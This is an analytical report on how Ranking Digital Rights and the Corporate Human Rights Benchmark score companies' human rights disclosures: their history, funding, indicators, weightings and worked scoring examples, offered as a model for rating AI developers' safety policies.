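# Ranking Digital Rights and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark as models for scoring AI safety policies

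## What are Ranking Digital Rights and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark?

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) and the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (CHRB) are two public indices of how large companies treat human rights. RDR covers internet platforms and telecommunications companies, and mainly assesses privacy and freedom of expression. CHRB covers industries with long physical supply chains, such as mining, clothing and food, and assesses the treatment of workers and communities. Both projects date from 2013 and publish their results free of charge. Their researchers check what a company has published about its own conduct against a fixed list of standards, then give it a score that readers can compare with its competitors' scores. Organisations that now rate the safety policies of AI developers do much the same work but have far less experience.

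An indicator is one standard on the list, for instance that the company should publish a policy commitment to human rights. Disclosure is whatever the company has made public about its commitments, its processes or their results.

### The UN Guiding Principles

Most of the standards derive from one document, the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011. It covers the duty of states to protect people against abuse by businesses, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and access to remedy for people whose rights a company or a state has violated. The principles apply to every business, whatever its size or sector, but they create no new obligations in international law.

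The core principle for companies is Principle 15, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*. Under it, a company should have a policy commitment to respect human rights, carry out human rights due diligence, and have processes through which people can get a remedy for harm it caused or contributed to. Due diligence means finding the company's effects on human rights, preventing or reducing the harmful ones, and accounting for how it deals with them. For a clothing company, the commitment might be a statement about the rights of workers in its suppliers' factories. Due diligence would include finding out which of those factories lock their fire exits, getting them unlocked, and reporting on it. Remedy would include a complaints line for those workers and compensation for the injured.

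The official commentary on Principle 15 adds that companies need to "know and show that they respect human rights". Outsiders can check the showing by reading what companies publish, so published policies became something to score. A company with a good internal process that it never describes in public has done only half of what the commentary calls for. Under Principle 3, states should encourage companies, and where appropriate require them, to communicate how they address their human rights impacts. The commentary on Principle 3 accepts anything from informal talks with affected people to formal public reporting. So after 2011 there was an agreed list of things a company should have and a reason to expect some public evidence of them. However, the Principles had no legal force of their own, and it was unclear who would check for that evidence.

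### Ranking Digital Rights

Rebecca MacKinnon, who wrote *Consent of the Networked*, a book on the power of companies and governments over the internet, founded RDR in 2013 and developed its first method with the University of Pennsylvania. The field already had a voluntary body, the Global Network Initiative, in which technology companies, campaigners, investors and academics work on free expression and privacy. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights pays tribute to departing founder Rebecca MacKinnon*, she thought the initiative left out many of the human rights effects of companies' business models and design choices. She wanted a regular global ranking and modelled it on the benchmarks then emerging on environmental sustainability, labour practices and political donations.

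The first RDR index came out in November 2015 and covered 16 internet and telecommunications companies. The second edition, in 2017, covered 22 companies and the 2019 edition covered 24, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ranking Digital Rights*. Since 2022, RDR has published separate editions for platforms and telecommunications companies. The 2025 platform edition covered 14 companies and 43 of their services, including WhatsApp, WeChat, Alexa and Siri. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) reported that no company scored above 50 percent. The index examines more than 300 aspects of company policy, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025). The latest edition, released in June 2026, covers 12 telecommunications companies, with Telefónica first at 57 percent (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026).

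RDR developed within New America, a think tank in Washington. On 1 January 2024 it moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), an Amsterdam non-profit that scores 2,000 large companies on their contribution to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The two organisations and RDR explained the move in WBA's *Transition of Ranking Digital Rights from New America*. In April 2026 RDR became independent under the fiscal sponsorship of Superbloom Design, an established non-profit that receives and administers RDR's money.

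The organisation that hosts a ranking can affect its results. The 2025 edition dropped Yahoo, which had done comparatively well in earlier years, because its private-equity ownership did not fit WBA's criteria for selecting companies. Comparisons of the 2022 and 2025 tables need to account for this removal, which was unrelated to Yahoo's policies. In its announcement of independence, *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, Ranking Digital Rights promised a new programme on companies that supply generative AI.

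### The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark

The idea for CHRB dates from 2013, and six organisations announced the project on 3 December 2014. *Launch of the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2014), by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), lists two investment firms, Aviva Investors and Calvert Investments; EIRIS, which researches companies for investors; VBDO, a Dutch association of investors for sustainable development; and two non-profits, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre and IHRB itself. A later history, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *CHRB 2017–2019*, gives a slightly different list of founders, which leaves out Calvert and VBDO and adds two asset managers, APG and Nordea. The later list most likely reflects a later membership, since APG and Nordea were paying members by 2018.

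The founders planned to rank 500 companies in four sectors. What they published on 13 March 2017, after two years of consultation on the method, was a ranking of 98 companies from three: agricultural products, apparel and extractives (oil, gas and mining). They had selected 100 large listed companies, and mergers and acquisitions removed two. (WBA's history gives 106 for the same edition. Eight of the companies belonged to both agriculture and apparel, so someone has probably counted them twice.)

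Companies scored poorly on the benchmark in 2017. The average score was 28.7 percent, according to the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark's *Key Findings 2017* (2017), and only three companies scored above 60. IHRB's *The First Wide-Scale Publicly Available Benchmark on Corporate Human Rights Performance* (2017) reports that 63 of the 98 scored below 30. At the benchmark's launch in 2014, Steve Waygood of Aviva Investors had hoped it would help make the Guiding Principles routine corporate practice by 2017, six years after their approval.

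CHRB became part of WBA in 2019. That year's edition covered 195 companies and included manufacturers of information and communications technology as a fourth sector. Car makers later became the fifth, and the benchmark then covered 230 companies, according to IHRB's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark*. The January 2026 edition covers about 100 companies in the same five sectors, a fifth of the founders' original target.

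The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) now scores these companies on five areas that closely follow the Guiding Principles. According to its *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark*, three of them correspond to the three parts of Principle 15: policy commitments, due diligence, and remedies. The other two cover whether the board takes responsibility for human rights and whether the commitment is part of the company's management systems and culture.

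### Why rank companies in public?

Neither rater can compel a company to do anything, so both rely on a theory of change, an account of how publishing a ranking should lead to better conduct. In *Who We Are*, Ranking Digital Rights reasons that scoring companies against "high but achievable goals" gives them an incentive to improve their policies and practices over time. CHRB's founders likewise wanted companies to compete in a race to the top, and they pointed to two rankings that they believed had already started one: the Access to Medicine Index among drug companies, and Oxfam's Behind the Brands among ten food and drink companies.

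Companies' concern for their image would not achieve much by itself, so the raters rely on other people to use the scores. Investors can question a company's directors, lawmakers can see which duties companies neglect when they are not required to meet them, and campaigners can name the worst performers. In the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark's *Progress Report* (2018), the Dutch government's human rights ambassador added that consumers can use the scores to choose what to buy and employees can use them to question their managers. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA)'s *Annual Report 2025* describes three pathways: companies learn from their own scorecards and from their peers, outsiders put pressure on those that do not, and WBA works with UN bodies and regulators to turn its expectations into norms and eventually into rules.

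A company near the top can publicize its result. WBA published the current CHRB ranking on 14 January 2026, and on 27 January Eni (2026), the Italian oil and gas company, issued a press release about its first place. It is less clear what motivates a company in the middle or at the bottom to act. After the first ranking, a coalition of more than 85 investors with over $5 trillion under management had a letter sent to every ranked company, asking what it would do about its results. By April 2018, 29 of the 98 had formally replied, and the quality of their answers was mixed. CHRB reported that the message might not yet be getting through to the majority. Waygood, by then its chair, wrote in the same report that investors had better data but that nobody had yet seen it cause large movements of capital.

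### Who pays for the scores?

A rater that took money from the companies it scores would have a reason to score them leniently. In *Donate*, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) pledges to accept nothing from companies that it ranks or may rank in future, or from their competitors. Grants and a limited amount of paid work fund it. RDR listed its funders as of June 2020 as the US State Department's human rights bureau and seven philanthropic organisations, including the Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society foundations. It also stated that New America's board and chief executive had never taken part in selecting or scoring companies. The rule does not cover funding from governments, although RDR scores companies on how openly they handle government demands for user data. The same page lists CHRB for "methodology research support", so the two indices have had some contact over method.

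CHRB's initial funding came from membership fees paid by three investors, Aviva, APG and Nordea, and from grants by the British, Dutch and Swiss governments and a Joseph Rowntree charity. The investors were paying for data they wanted to use, so they had a reason to want it to be accurate. But asset managers of this kind tend to own shares in large listed companies, so they had closer ties to the scored companies than RDR's donors did.

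CHRB's funding has been part of WBA's since 2019. WBA secured €12.85 million in 2025, about a third of it from governments and the rest from private philanthropy. The largest contributions in its accounts for that year came from the IKEA Foundation (about €4.0 million) and the Dutch foreign ministry (€3.6 million). Donors also withdrew across the whole field that year, and WBA went from 140 people in January to 82 in December. When RDR announced its independence, it listed pressure to accept corporate funding among the dangers for groups like itself. Refusing company money protects a rater's judgement but leaves the rater dependent on a few donors, which is a risk because an index is most useful when it comes out year after year.

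### Scoring a text that the company wrote

Both indices score companies mostly on documents, most of which the companies wrote themselves, and the indices' makers admit that this is a compromise. CHRB warned readers of its first ranking that the scores would always be "a proxy for good human rights management". A zero on an indicator meant only that the researchers had not found the required elements in public documents, and the company might still be doing what the indicator covered. CHRB advised readers to look at broad performance bands and put little weight on exact scores.

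A company that behaves well but publishes little will score badly. CHRB conceded in 2018 that companies that had made the effort to publish did relatively well against "peers with less appetite for disclosure". A company can also score well by writing a good policy and doing little about it, and the raters' own findings give reason to suspect that some do. In the 2017 ranking, companies did better on commitments than on processes, and better on processes than on evidence that they had carried anything out. In the 2026 edition, 87 percent of companies write human rights into their contracts with suppliers, but only 39 percent commit themselves to responsible purchasing. WBA worries that suppliers must meet the standard while their customers push down prices and pay late. RDR found in 2025 that 11 of the 14 platforms disclosed nothing about the advertisements they had removed for breaking the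 platforms' rules, so a reader could not tell whether those rules were enforced.

Raters of AI developers start from the same position. They rely mainly on the safety framework, a developer's published policy on the risks at which it will add safeguards or hold back a model. The developer writes the framework, sets its thresholds, and does much of the testing that determines whether a model has reached them. The older indices have one advantage, which is that people who live near a mine or work in a garment factory can witness abuses. For its first ranking, CHRB could use outside reports of serious abuses, from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre and from RepRisk, a data company, to score how companies responded. Before a model leaves the laboratory, only the developer's own staff and any outside testers it has let in can observe problems with it.

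## How does Ranking Digital Rights turn a policy into a number?

To assess whether a company respects its users' rights, RDR asks several hundred narrow questions. Researchers answer each one from the company's published documents, and RDR gives each answer 0, 50 or 100 points and averages the points. Most of the judgement goes into wording the questions, reading the documents, and deciding how many questions to ask about each subject.

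### Norms and questions

Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* describes 58 indicators in three categories. Governance covers a company's human rights commitments, the people who oversee them, its due diligence and its remedies. Freedom of expression covers the company's rules for content and advertising, how it enforces them, and how it handles demands to block content or close accounts. Privacy covers how the company collects, shares and secures user data.

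Each indicator begins with a norm, which states what the company should do, followed by elements, which are the questions researchers answer. The norm of the first governance indicator, G1, is that the company should publish a formal commitment to respect users' rights to expression, information and privacy. G1 has three elements: whether the company has made an explicit commitment on expression, on privacy, and on its development and use of algorithmic systems. In the indicator document for its 2020 edition, Ranking Digital Rights (2020) also gives researchers guidance on what deserves credit and where to look, for example in a human rights policy or an annual report.

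Most elements are about disclosure, and many contain the phrase "clearly disclose", which sets a minimum standard for the wording. Others read like questions about conduct, such as whether the company assesses how local laws affect privacy, but researchers still answer them from what the company has published. RDR expects the company to disclose that it carries out such assessments and what they cover, but not their detailed results, which may be sensitive.

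The content of a policy sometimes matters as well. Deutsche Telekom's zero-rating programme, StreamOn, let customers use certain services without using up their data allowance. The company ended it after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice and action by the German regulator. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Deutsche Telekom AG*, the company now receives full credit for committing not to prioritise, block or delay traffic beyond what the network needs. It presumably could not have earned this credit by openly explaining how it favoured some traffic, even though RDR usually describes its results as transparency scores.

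### Five possible answers

Researchers choose one of five answers for each element.

| Answer | When researchers give it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The disclosure meets the requirement | 100 |
| Partial | The disclosure meets some of the requirement, or is not comprehensive enough | 50 |
| No | The company has published something relevant, but it does not contain what the element requires | 0 |
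| No disclosure found | Researchers found nothing on the company's website that answers the question | 0 |
| Not applicable | The element does not fit the company or service | Left out of the average |

RDR records "no" and "no disclosure found" separately, although both earn no points, probably because they are different findings. A "no" means that a researcher had a relevant text and the required information was not in it. "No disclosure found" means that researchers found no relevant text, though one may exist. A company can correct that answer by pointing to a page they missed, but to change a "no" it has to dispute their reading or publish something better. The distinction also helps anyone who uses the data. If most companies get a "no" on an element, they are writing about the subject without disclosing what RDR looks for, whereas if most get "no disclosure found", they are publishing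 nothing about it.

The "partial" answer is much coarser, because a company that meets nearly all of a requirement gets the same 50 points as one that meets only a small part of it.

### A worked example

Under indicator G2, a company's senior leadership should oversee how its policies and practices affect two rights, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. RDR divides the indicator into six elements, one for each right at each level of leadership (the board, executives and managers). For each element, RDR checks whether the company clearly discloses that this level oversees this right. Its guidance adds that the description of the committee, team or officer's responsibilities should name the right.

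Suppose that a company's board charter makes a committee responsible for privacy and does not mention expression. An executive is in charge of privacy, and another is in charge of "content issues", which covers part of freedom of expression. A team of managers handles privacy, and researchers find nothing about who handles expression at that level. The company and its answers are invented:

| Level | Freedom of expression | Privacy |
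|---|---|---|
| Board | No: 0 | Yes: 100 |
| Executives | Partial: 50 | Yes: 100 |
| Managers | No disclosure found: 0 | Yes: 100 |

The six answers add up to 350 points, and dividing by 6 gives the company a score of 58.3 on G2, assuming RDR scores this indicator at only one level of the company. If the company rewrote the executive's job description to name freedom of expression, the score would rise to 66.7, even if no one's work changed.

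Each element counts for a sixth of the indicator, so board oversight adds as much to the score as oversight by a team of managers. A company whose board ignored both rights could still score 66.7.

The "not applicable" answer can also change a score a lot. If a researcher wrongly gave it for the two elements that earned zero, the same 350 points would be averaged over four elements and the score would rise to 87.5. The risk is small for G2, since every large company has a board and managers, but larger for elements about particular products. In 2019, for instance, one element on the enforcement of terms of service did not apply to search engines.

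In the 2026 edition, Vodafone had strong oversight of both rights at all levels, while Deutsche Telekom did not show that its supervisory board clearly oversaw either. Ooredoo, the Qatari company in last place, rose from 9 points in 2022 to 14 in 2026. Ranking Digital Rights attributes much of the gain to better disclosure on governance, particularly of board and executive oversight.

### Which part of the company gets the score?

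A large company publishes documents at several levels, and these sometimes conflict. RDR examines the policies of the parent company and of selected services. For telecommunications companies, it also examines the operating company, the subsidiary that runs the business in the home market, because most parents do not sell phone contracts themselves. For Vodafone in 2026, RDR assessed the parent, its British operating company VodafoneThree, and three British services: prepaid mobile, postpaid mobile and fixed-line broadband.

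In the 2019 edition, Ranking Digital Rights calculated the expression and privacy scores by averaging the scores of a company's individual services. Scores on governance indicators could also include the parent and the operating company, depending on the indicator and the type of company. The 2026 company pages still describe the scores as averages across services, with equal weight for each. A company that scored 30 for prepaid mobile, 30 for postpaid and 45 for broadband on an indicator would get 35.

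Equal weights are easy to understand, but they don't reflect how many people use each service. In Ranking Digital Rights' *Microsoft Corp* (2025), Skype's policies counted as much as LinkedIn's, even though LinkedIn has over a billion members and Microsoft was about to close Skype to individual users.

RDR also scores the version of a policy that applies in the company's home market, so for Meta it reads the American privacy policy. For some companies, this leaves out most users. Vodafone has around 300 million subscribers in 15 countries, and only about 27 million of them are with VodafoneThree, its home-market operator. Scoring only the home market probably raises the companies' scores. In RDR's *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026), director Jan Rydzak described telecommunications companies as "consistently less transparent outside their home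 markets".

Axiata, a Malaysian group, shows how much a company's score can depend on one level. In December 2022 its subsidiary Celcom merged with Digi, the Malaysian subsidiary of Norway's Telenor. The merged company, CelcomDigi, adopted Digi's human rights commitment and had clearer oversight and due diligence than Axiata itself. RDR now scores Axiata as the parent, CelcomDigi as the operating company and the Celcom brand as the service. Axiata's governance score rose by more than ten points as a result, although Ranking Digital Rights' *Axiata Group Berhad* notes that the parent did not make comparable disclosures. At the service level, Celcom had become less open in some respects, removing the Malay versions of its terms of service and privacy policy and leaving only the English ones.

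So a group can improve its score by merging with a business that has better policies. This is reasonable if the score is meant to show what protections Malaysian customers have, but misleading if an investor reads it as a judgement of Axiata's own management.

### How do researchers check one another?

Two careful people might disagree about whether "content issues" deserves partial credit or none, so RDR uses a seven-step process. One researcher collects the documents and answers every element, and a second checks those answers. RDR's staff then compare the two sets and resolve the differences. Many of the researchers come from outside the organisation, since they need to read policies in the language of each company's market. The 2019 edition had 32 external researchers from 17 countries.

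The fourth step is a horizontal review, in which staff compare all the companies' answers on an indicator to make sure that similar disclosures get similar credit. Earlier steps mostly go company by company, so one researcher may have been stricter with Orange than another was with MTN. After companies comment on their draft results, staff do a second horizontal review and then calculate the final scores.

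The 2020 process had only one horizontal review, which came after the companies' comments. Adding an earlier one lets companies see drafts that staff have already checked for consistency. The later review is still necessary because a change in one company's favour can create a new inconsistency. If a company convinces RDR that a phrase deserves full credit, every other company that uses a similar phrase should get full credit too.

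In 2020, RDR had its researchers start with the previous edition's answers, verify them, and reassess an element if the policy had changed. This saves work and makes a score less likely to change just because a new person is reading the same text. It also makes old mistakes more likely to go uncorrected, since people tend to accept an answer that is already there.

RDR does find old mistakes, or at least readings that it no longer accepts. Telefónica's disclosures became weaker between 2022 and 2026, but its total stayed at 57 because, as Ranking Digital Rights' *Telefónica, S.A* explains, RDR had re-evaluated several elements and the revisions offset the decline. The re-evaluation is to RDR's credit, but it also gives some idea of the margin of error, since changes in how researchers read the company's texts affected the score about as much as four years of policy changes. *Methods & Standards*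 doesn't report how often the first and second researchers disagree, which would be a more direct measure.

The 2026 edition, published on 22 June 2026, covers only policies that were active on 31 August 2025, so its results were almost ten months old when it came out. RDR did not count AT&T's report that it blocks more than two billion spam calls a month, because the report came after the cutoff.

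### The scores, and the weights behind them

Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* gives total scores for all 12 telecommunications companies in the 2026 edition. Telefónica leads with 57 percent, followed by MTN (42), América Móvil (41), Deutsche Telekom (40), Vodafone (39), AT&T and Telenor (38 each) and Orange (36). The other four score much lower: e&, from the United Arab Emirates (21), Axiata and Bharti Airtel (20 each) and Ooredoo (14). The average is 34, up from 29 in 2022.

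In the 2025 platform edition, Microsoft came first with 50 percent, and eight of the 14 companies scored 40 percent or less. X, which had long been at the top, fell to seventh place. The World Benchmarking Alliance says this was the largest drop in the history of the index.

The table below gives category scores for 12 companies, taken from RDR's company pages and from the World Benchmarking Alliance, which lists both editions together. The plain average, which RDR does not publish, is the average of the three category scores.

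| Company | Edition | Governance | Expression | Privacy | Plain average | RDR's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2025 | 59 | 44 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| Alphabet | 2025 | 58 | 44 | 49 | 50 | 49 |
| Meta | 2025 | 64 | 38 | 46 | 49 | 47 |
| Apple | 2025 | 50 | 22 | 55 | 42 | 44 |
| Kakao | 2025 | 48 | 42 | 44 | 45 | 44 |
| ByteDance | 2025 | 11 | 54 | 46 | 37 | 43 |
| Telefónica | 2026 | 80 | 39 | 60 | 60 | 57 |
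| MTN | 2026 | 67 | 35 | 37 | 46 | 42 |
| América Móvil | 2026 | 64 | 22 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| Deutsche Telekom | 2026 | 54 | 16 | 52 | 41 | 40 |
| Vodafone | 2026 | 62 | 24 | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| Axiata | 2026 | 38 | 4 | 24 | 22 | 20 |

The last two columns differ because RDR calculates the total by averaging the indicators, and the three categories contain different numbers of them. Ranking Digital Rights' *Vodafone Group Plc* gives category scores of 62, 24 and 41, which average about 42, but a total of 39. The 2020 document lists 11 indicators for governance, 24 for expression and 23 for privacy. Vodafone scored highest in governance, which has the fewest indicators, so that score raises its total less than it raises the average of the three categories.

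The effect is larger for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and goes the other way. A plain average would give it 37, but RDR's total is 43. ByteDance scored 11 on governance but led all platforms on expression, thanks to good reporting on its content decisions. Apple and Vodafone have the same plain average, but Apple's total is five points higher. Apple's best category is privacy, which has about twice as many indicators as governance.

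One can try to reproduce the totals by multiplying each category score by its number of indicators:

total = (governance × 11 + expression × 24 + privacy × 21) ÷ 56

The formula counts 21 privacy indicators because two of the 23 apply only to platforms. It gives 38 for Vodafone (published score 39), 55 for Telefónica (published score 57) and 37 for Deutsche Telekom (published score 40). Using the full list therefore gives the expression category too much weight, probably because RDR left out further expression indicators that did not apply to these companies' services. The exact weights differ between companies, and working them out requires the full dataset, which RDR publishes.

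Because RDR weights indicators equally, it avoids having to argue about whether encryption matters more than a complaints process, and nobody can accuse it of choosing weights to favour a company. But a subject's weight still depends on how many indicators RDR divides it into. Eight of the 24 expression indicators are about whether users can find and understand policies and whether the company tells them about changes. One is about network shutdowns, in which a government orders a company to cut off service to an area. RDR considers shutdowns a severe threat to human rights and cites a count of 313 in 52 countries in 2025, but a telecommunications company that publishes nothing about them loses only about two points out of 100.

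An element also counts for more when its indicator has fewer elements. G1 has three, so a published commitment to human rights in algorithmic systems can add about 0.6 points to a company's total. The indicator on assessing the effects of government regulation has 11, so having an outside party assure the company's assessments adds less than 0.2 points, though a similar element recurs in other indicators on due diligence. Outside assurance is surely harder to arrange than a commitment is to publish, and it is probably more informative.

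These fractions matter because many companies have similar scores. Seven of the 12 telecommunications companies scored between 36 and 42. Vodafone lost two points between 2022 and 2026 and fell from second place to fifth, partly because competitors improved. Different answers on four or five elements, for all its services, could account for a two-point change. It seems safe to conclude from the totals that Telefónica discloses more than Vodafone and that Vodafone discloses more than Ooredoo, but not that Deutsche Telekom, at 40, discloses more than Vodafone, at 39.

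RDR's "lenses", which are sets of indicators on one theme from all three categories, show some of the differences that the totals obscure. Telenor's total of 38 places it in the middle of the ranking, but it leads on network management with 60 percent. Deutsche Telekom leads on the handling of data. On requests from private parties, such as a company that wants content removed, Telefónica scores 100 percent and seven others score zero. RDR has 36 elements in 10 indicators on algorithmic systems, according to its *Signal vs noise*. The industry average on these is 15 percent, less than half the average total.

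## How does the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark score companies?

CHRB's researchers, like RDR's, answer a fixed list of questions from a company's public documents. Unlike RDR, WBA decides in advance how many of the 100 points each subject is worth. In CHRB's full method, a fifth of the points also depend on how a company responds when outsiders accuse it of a serious abuse, and RDR has no comparable component.

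### Measurement themes and their weights

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) groups CHRB indicators into weighted measurement themes. Its *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024) has seven themes and 63 indicators, some of which apply only to certain industries. WBA scored only five of the themes for the ranking it published in January 2026. Its *Prioritized application of the CHRB Methodology* (2025) describes the cut as a temporary adaptation to "current operational realities".

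| Measurement theme | Weight, 2017 to 2020 methods | Weight, full method for 2026 | Weight, 2026 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Board accountability | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Embedding human rights in management | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Human rights due diligence | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Remedies and complaints channels | 15 | 20 | 34 |
| Practices by sector | 20 | 20 | Not scored |
| Response to serious allegations | 20 | 20 | Not scored |
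| Transparency | 10 | No longer a theme | No longer a theme |

The theme on sector practices is the most concrete. It covers subjects such as living wages, child labour, forced labour and union rights, usually with one indicator for the company's own operations and another for its supply chain. For example, electronics and car makers get credit for publishing a list of the smelters and refiners in their supply chains that they judge to meet international standards on conflict minerals.

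The two themes that WBA left out of the 2026 ranking held 40 of the 100 points. WBA shared these among the other five roughly in proportion, so remedies went from 20 points to 34. A company's total in the ranking is therefore:

total = 0.08 × policy + 0.08 × board + 0.25 × embedding + 0.25 × due diligence + 0.34 × remedies

Eni, in first place, scored 50, 100, 93.8, 100 and 100 on these themes. The formula gives 94.45, and the published total is 94.4. Readers can check any company's total this way, which is harder with RDR's totals.

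Within a theme, all indicators count equally, and so do all elements within an indicator. This produces some odd weightings. In the 2026 ranking, a public commitment to respect human rights is worth 2 points because it is the only element in its indicator. Publishing the names and locations of its most significant suppliers earns a clothing company 1.8 points, although this takes far more work and lets outsiders check on the factories.

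### From two levels to "met" or "unmet"

CHRB's earlier editions used a more complicated scale. Under the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (2020) method, a company earned one point on an indicator for meeting the basic requirements (Score 1) and a second point for also meeting a fuller set (Score 2). WBA calls this a gated system because a company had to meet the Score 1 requirements to get full credit for Score 2.

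Many levels contained several requirements, and the word between them determined the credit. If it was "OR", the company had to meet only one. If it was "AND", the company needed all of them for the full point but got half a point for meeting some. A lower-case "and" added a detail to a single requirement, so a company couldn't get half a point for meeting only part of it. Some indicators also had "industry locks", which were extra requirements for companies in a particular industry. A company that met only the general requirement or only the lock could get half a point.

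CHRB loosened its requirement that companies meet Score 1 before earning credit for Score 2. In 2017, companies could score only 0, 1 or 2 on an indicator. From 2018, CHRB also gave half points, including half a point to a company that met some or all of Score 2 but none of Score 1.

In the 2024 method, researchers mark each element as met (1) or unmet (0), independently of the others, and the indicator score is the share of applicable elements that the company meets. WBA dropped the old scale's gates and half points after complaints that the scale was complex and hard to reproduce. Whether an element joins its requirements with "and" or "or" still affects the score. A company can meet the element on vulnerable groups by committing to respect any one of women's rights, children's rights or migrant workers' rights. Another element covers whether a complaints channel is available in all appropriate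 languages and whether workers know about it. A company that shows only one of these presumably scores 0 on that element, whereas RDR would probably give it a "partial".

### One indicator under both scales

Both the 2020 and 2024 methods have an indicator on whether a company considers human rights when it chooses and drops suppliers. In 2020, a clothing company met Score 1 by describing which human rights issues it considered and how suppliers' human rights performance affected which new ones it chose. For Score 2, it also had to describe how performance affected decisions to renew, expand or end contracts, and the industry lock required it to explain how it helped suppliers improve, with an example. The 2024 indicator has four elements: choosing suppliers, renewing or ending contracts, offering incentives such as higher prices or longer contracts, and supporting suppliers.

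Company A and Company B are invented clothing companies. Company A explains how it chooses suppliers and when it drops them, but publishes nothing about incentives or support. Company B explains when it drops suppliers and how it helps them improve, with an example, but publishes nothing about how it chooses them and offers no incentives.

| | 2020 method | 2024 method |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 for Score 1, plus 0.5 for half of Score 2: 1.5 out of 2, or 75% | 2 of 4 elements: 50% |
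| Company B | 0.5 for Score 2 without Score 1: 0.5 out of 2, or 25% | 2 of 4 elements: 50% |

A scored well above B on the old scale because A had the basic process in place, but they score the same on the new one. B arguably does more for the workers in its suppliers' factories, so the old scale could penalise a company that described the harder practice but omitted the easier one. But a company can now earn points for advanced practices without showing that it has the basic ones.

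In the full 2024 method, nine indicators in this theme apply to a clothing company and share 15 points. Each is worth 1.67 points, so a score of 50 percent on one indicator adds 0.83 points to the total. In the 2026 ranking, seven indicators share 25 points, so the same score adds 1.8 points.

### What makes an allegation serious?

Only the full method's theme on serious allegations starts from outside reports. The World Benchmarking Alliance accepts allegations only from sources covered by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre or by the complaints mechanism of the UN human rights office. The sources are mainly news articles and reports by international organisations, trade unions and campaign groups. In 2020, CHRB also used two commercial data providers, RepRisk and Vigeo Eiris. The theme excludes harms that a company reports itself, because other themes cover them.

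An allegation must concern harm that has already happened, normally within the three years before the research began. An older case can count if someone makes a new allegation about it, for instance that victims never received an effective remedy. The source must name the company, or a joint venture in which it holds at least 5 percent, and give enough detail to raise the question of whether the company is responsible.

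The harm must also be severe. The Guiding Principles judge severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and how hard it would be to restore them to their earlier position. WBA turns this into indicative thresholds for each type of abuse:

| Alleged harm | Examples of what meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Accident at the company's own operations | Five or more deaths or serious injuries, with an alleged failure to apply safety principles |
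| Accident at a supplier | Ten or more deaths or serious injuries, with the same kind of allegation |
| Repeated accidents | 12 deaths or 24 serious injuries within 12 months |
| Working hours | Forced overtime, or more than 60 hours a week on an ongoing basis |
| Union rights | Repeated refusal to recognise a union at one location over two years |
| Violence by security forces | At least one death, or torture or rape |
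| Land | Forced eviction of a community to clear land for the company |

A major accident can also qualify if it seems likely that only chance prevented this many deaths or injuries. The thresholds make CHRB's researchers more consistent, but they exclude many events. A fire that kills nine people at a supplier's factory may not count as an isolated event, although the same fire at the company's own factory would.

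### Scoring the response

CHRB does not judge whether an allegation is true. Its researchers score what the company did about it, mostly from the company's own documents, although WBA may accept unpublished evidence to protect victims or when a court case is under way. Three indicators are worth 6.7 points each in the full method:

- Public response, with two elements: the company has replied publicly, and its reply covers each aspect of the allegation in detail.
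- Investigation and action, with four elements: the company has engaged with the affected people to understand the causes, has identified what it believes the cause to be, has improved its management systems, and describes how the affected people's views influenced the changes.
- Remedy, with three elements: the company has provided a remedy or pressed a business partner to provide one, has evidence that the victims find the offer satisfactory, and has evidence that they received what was agreed.

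A company that publishes a detailed reply and does nothing else gets 6.7 of the 20 points. If a company faces several allegations, WBA averages the scores for its responses. A company with five allegations can therefore get the same score as a company with one if both respond equally well.

If a company rejects an allegation and provides detailed evidence that the harm did not occur, or that it had no direct link to the business responsible, WBA stops applying the elements on improved systems and remedy. This seems fair to wrongly accused companies, but it gives companies a reason to dispute their involvement, and researchers have to decide from documents whether the evidence is good enough.

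Few companies provide remedy. According to WiredGov, a British public-sector news service, 52 percent of companies in the 2022 edition faced at least one serious allegation. Of those, 72 percent publicly acknowledged an allegation, but only 14 percent resolved one. A theme that scored only public statements would have missed most of this gap.

### The score for a company with no allegation

WBA cannot score a response to an allegation that it has not found. It gives the company a proxy score, the average of its scores on the other themes. If a company averages 40 percent elsewhere, it gets 40 percent here, or 8 of the 20 points, and its total stays at about 40. In effect the theme drops out of the calculation. (This is exact if WBA weights the average by theme, which the method does not specify.)

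The total for a company that does face an allegation is:

total = 0.8 × average on the other themes + 0.2 × score for the response

The table applies this to a company with strong scores elsewhere and one with weak scores.

| Average on the other themes | No allegation found | Allegation, no response | Allegation, detailed public reply only | Allegation, full marks for the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
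| 70 | 70 | 56 | 62.7 | 76 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 14.7 | 28 |

So the rule gives no bonus for a clean record. The weak company scores higher if someone accuses it of a grave abuse and it publishes a detailed reply. An allegation raises a company's total whenever its response scores better than the rest of its work. This is defensible for a theme about responses, but it would seem strange to a reader who takes the total as a measure of respect for human rights.

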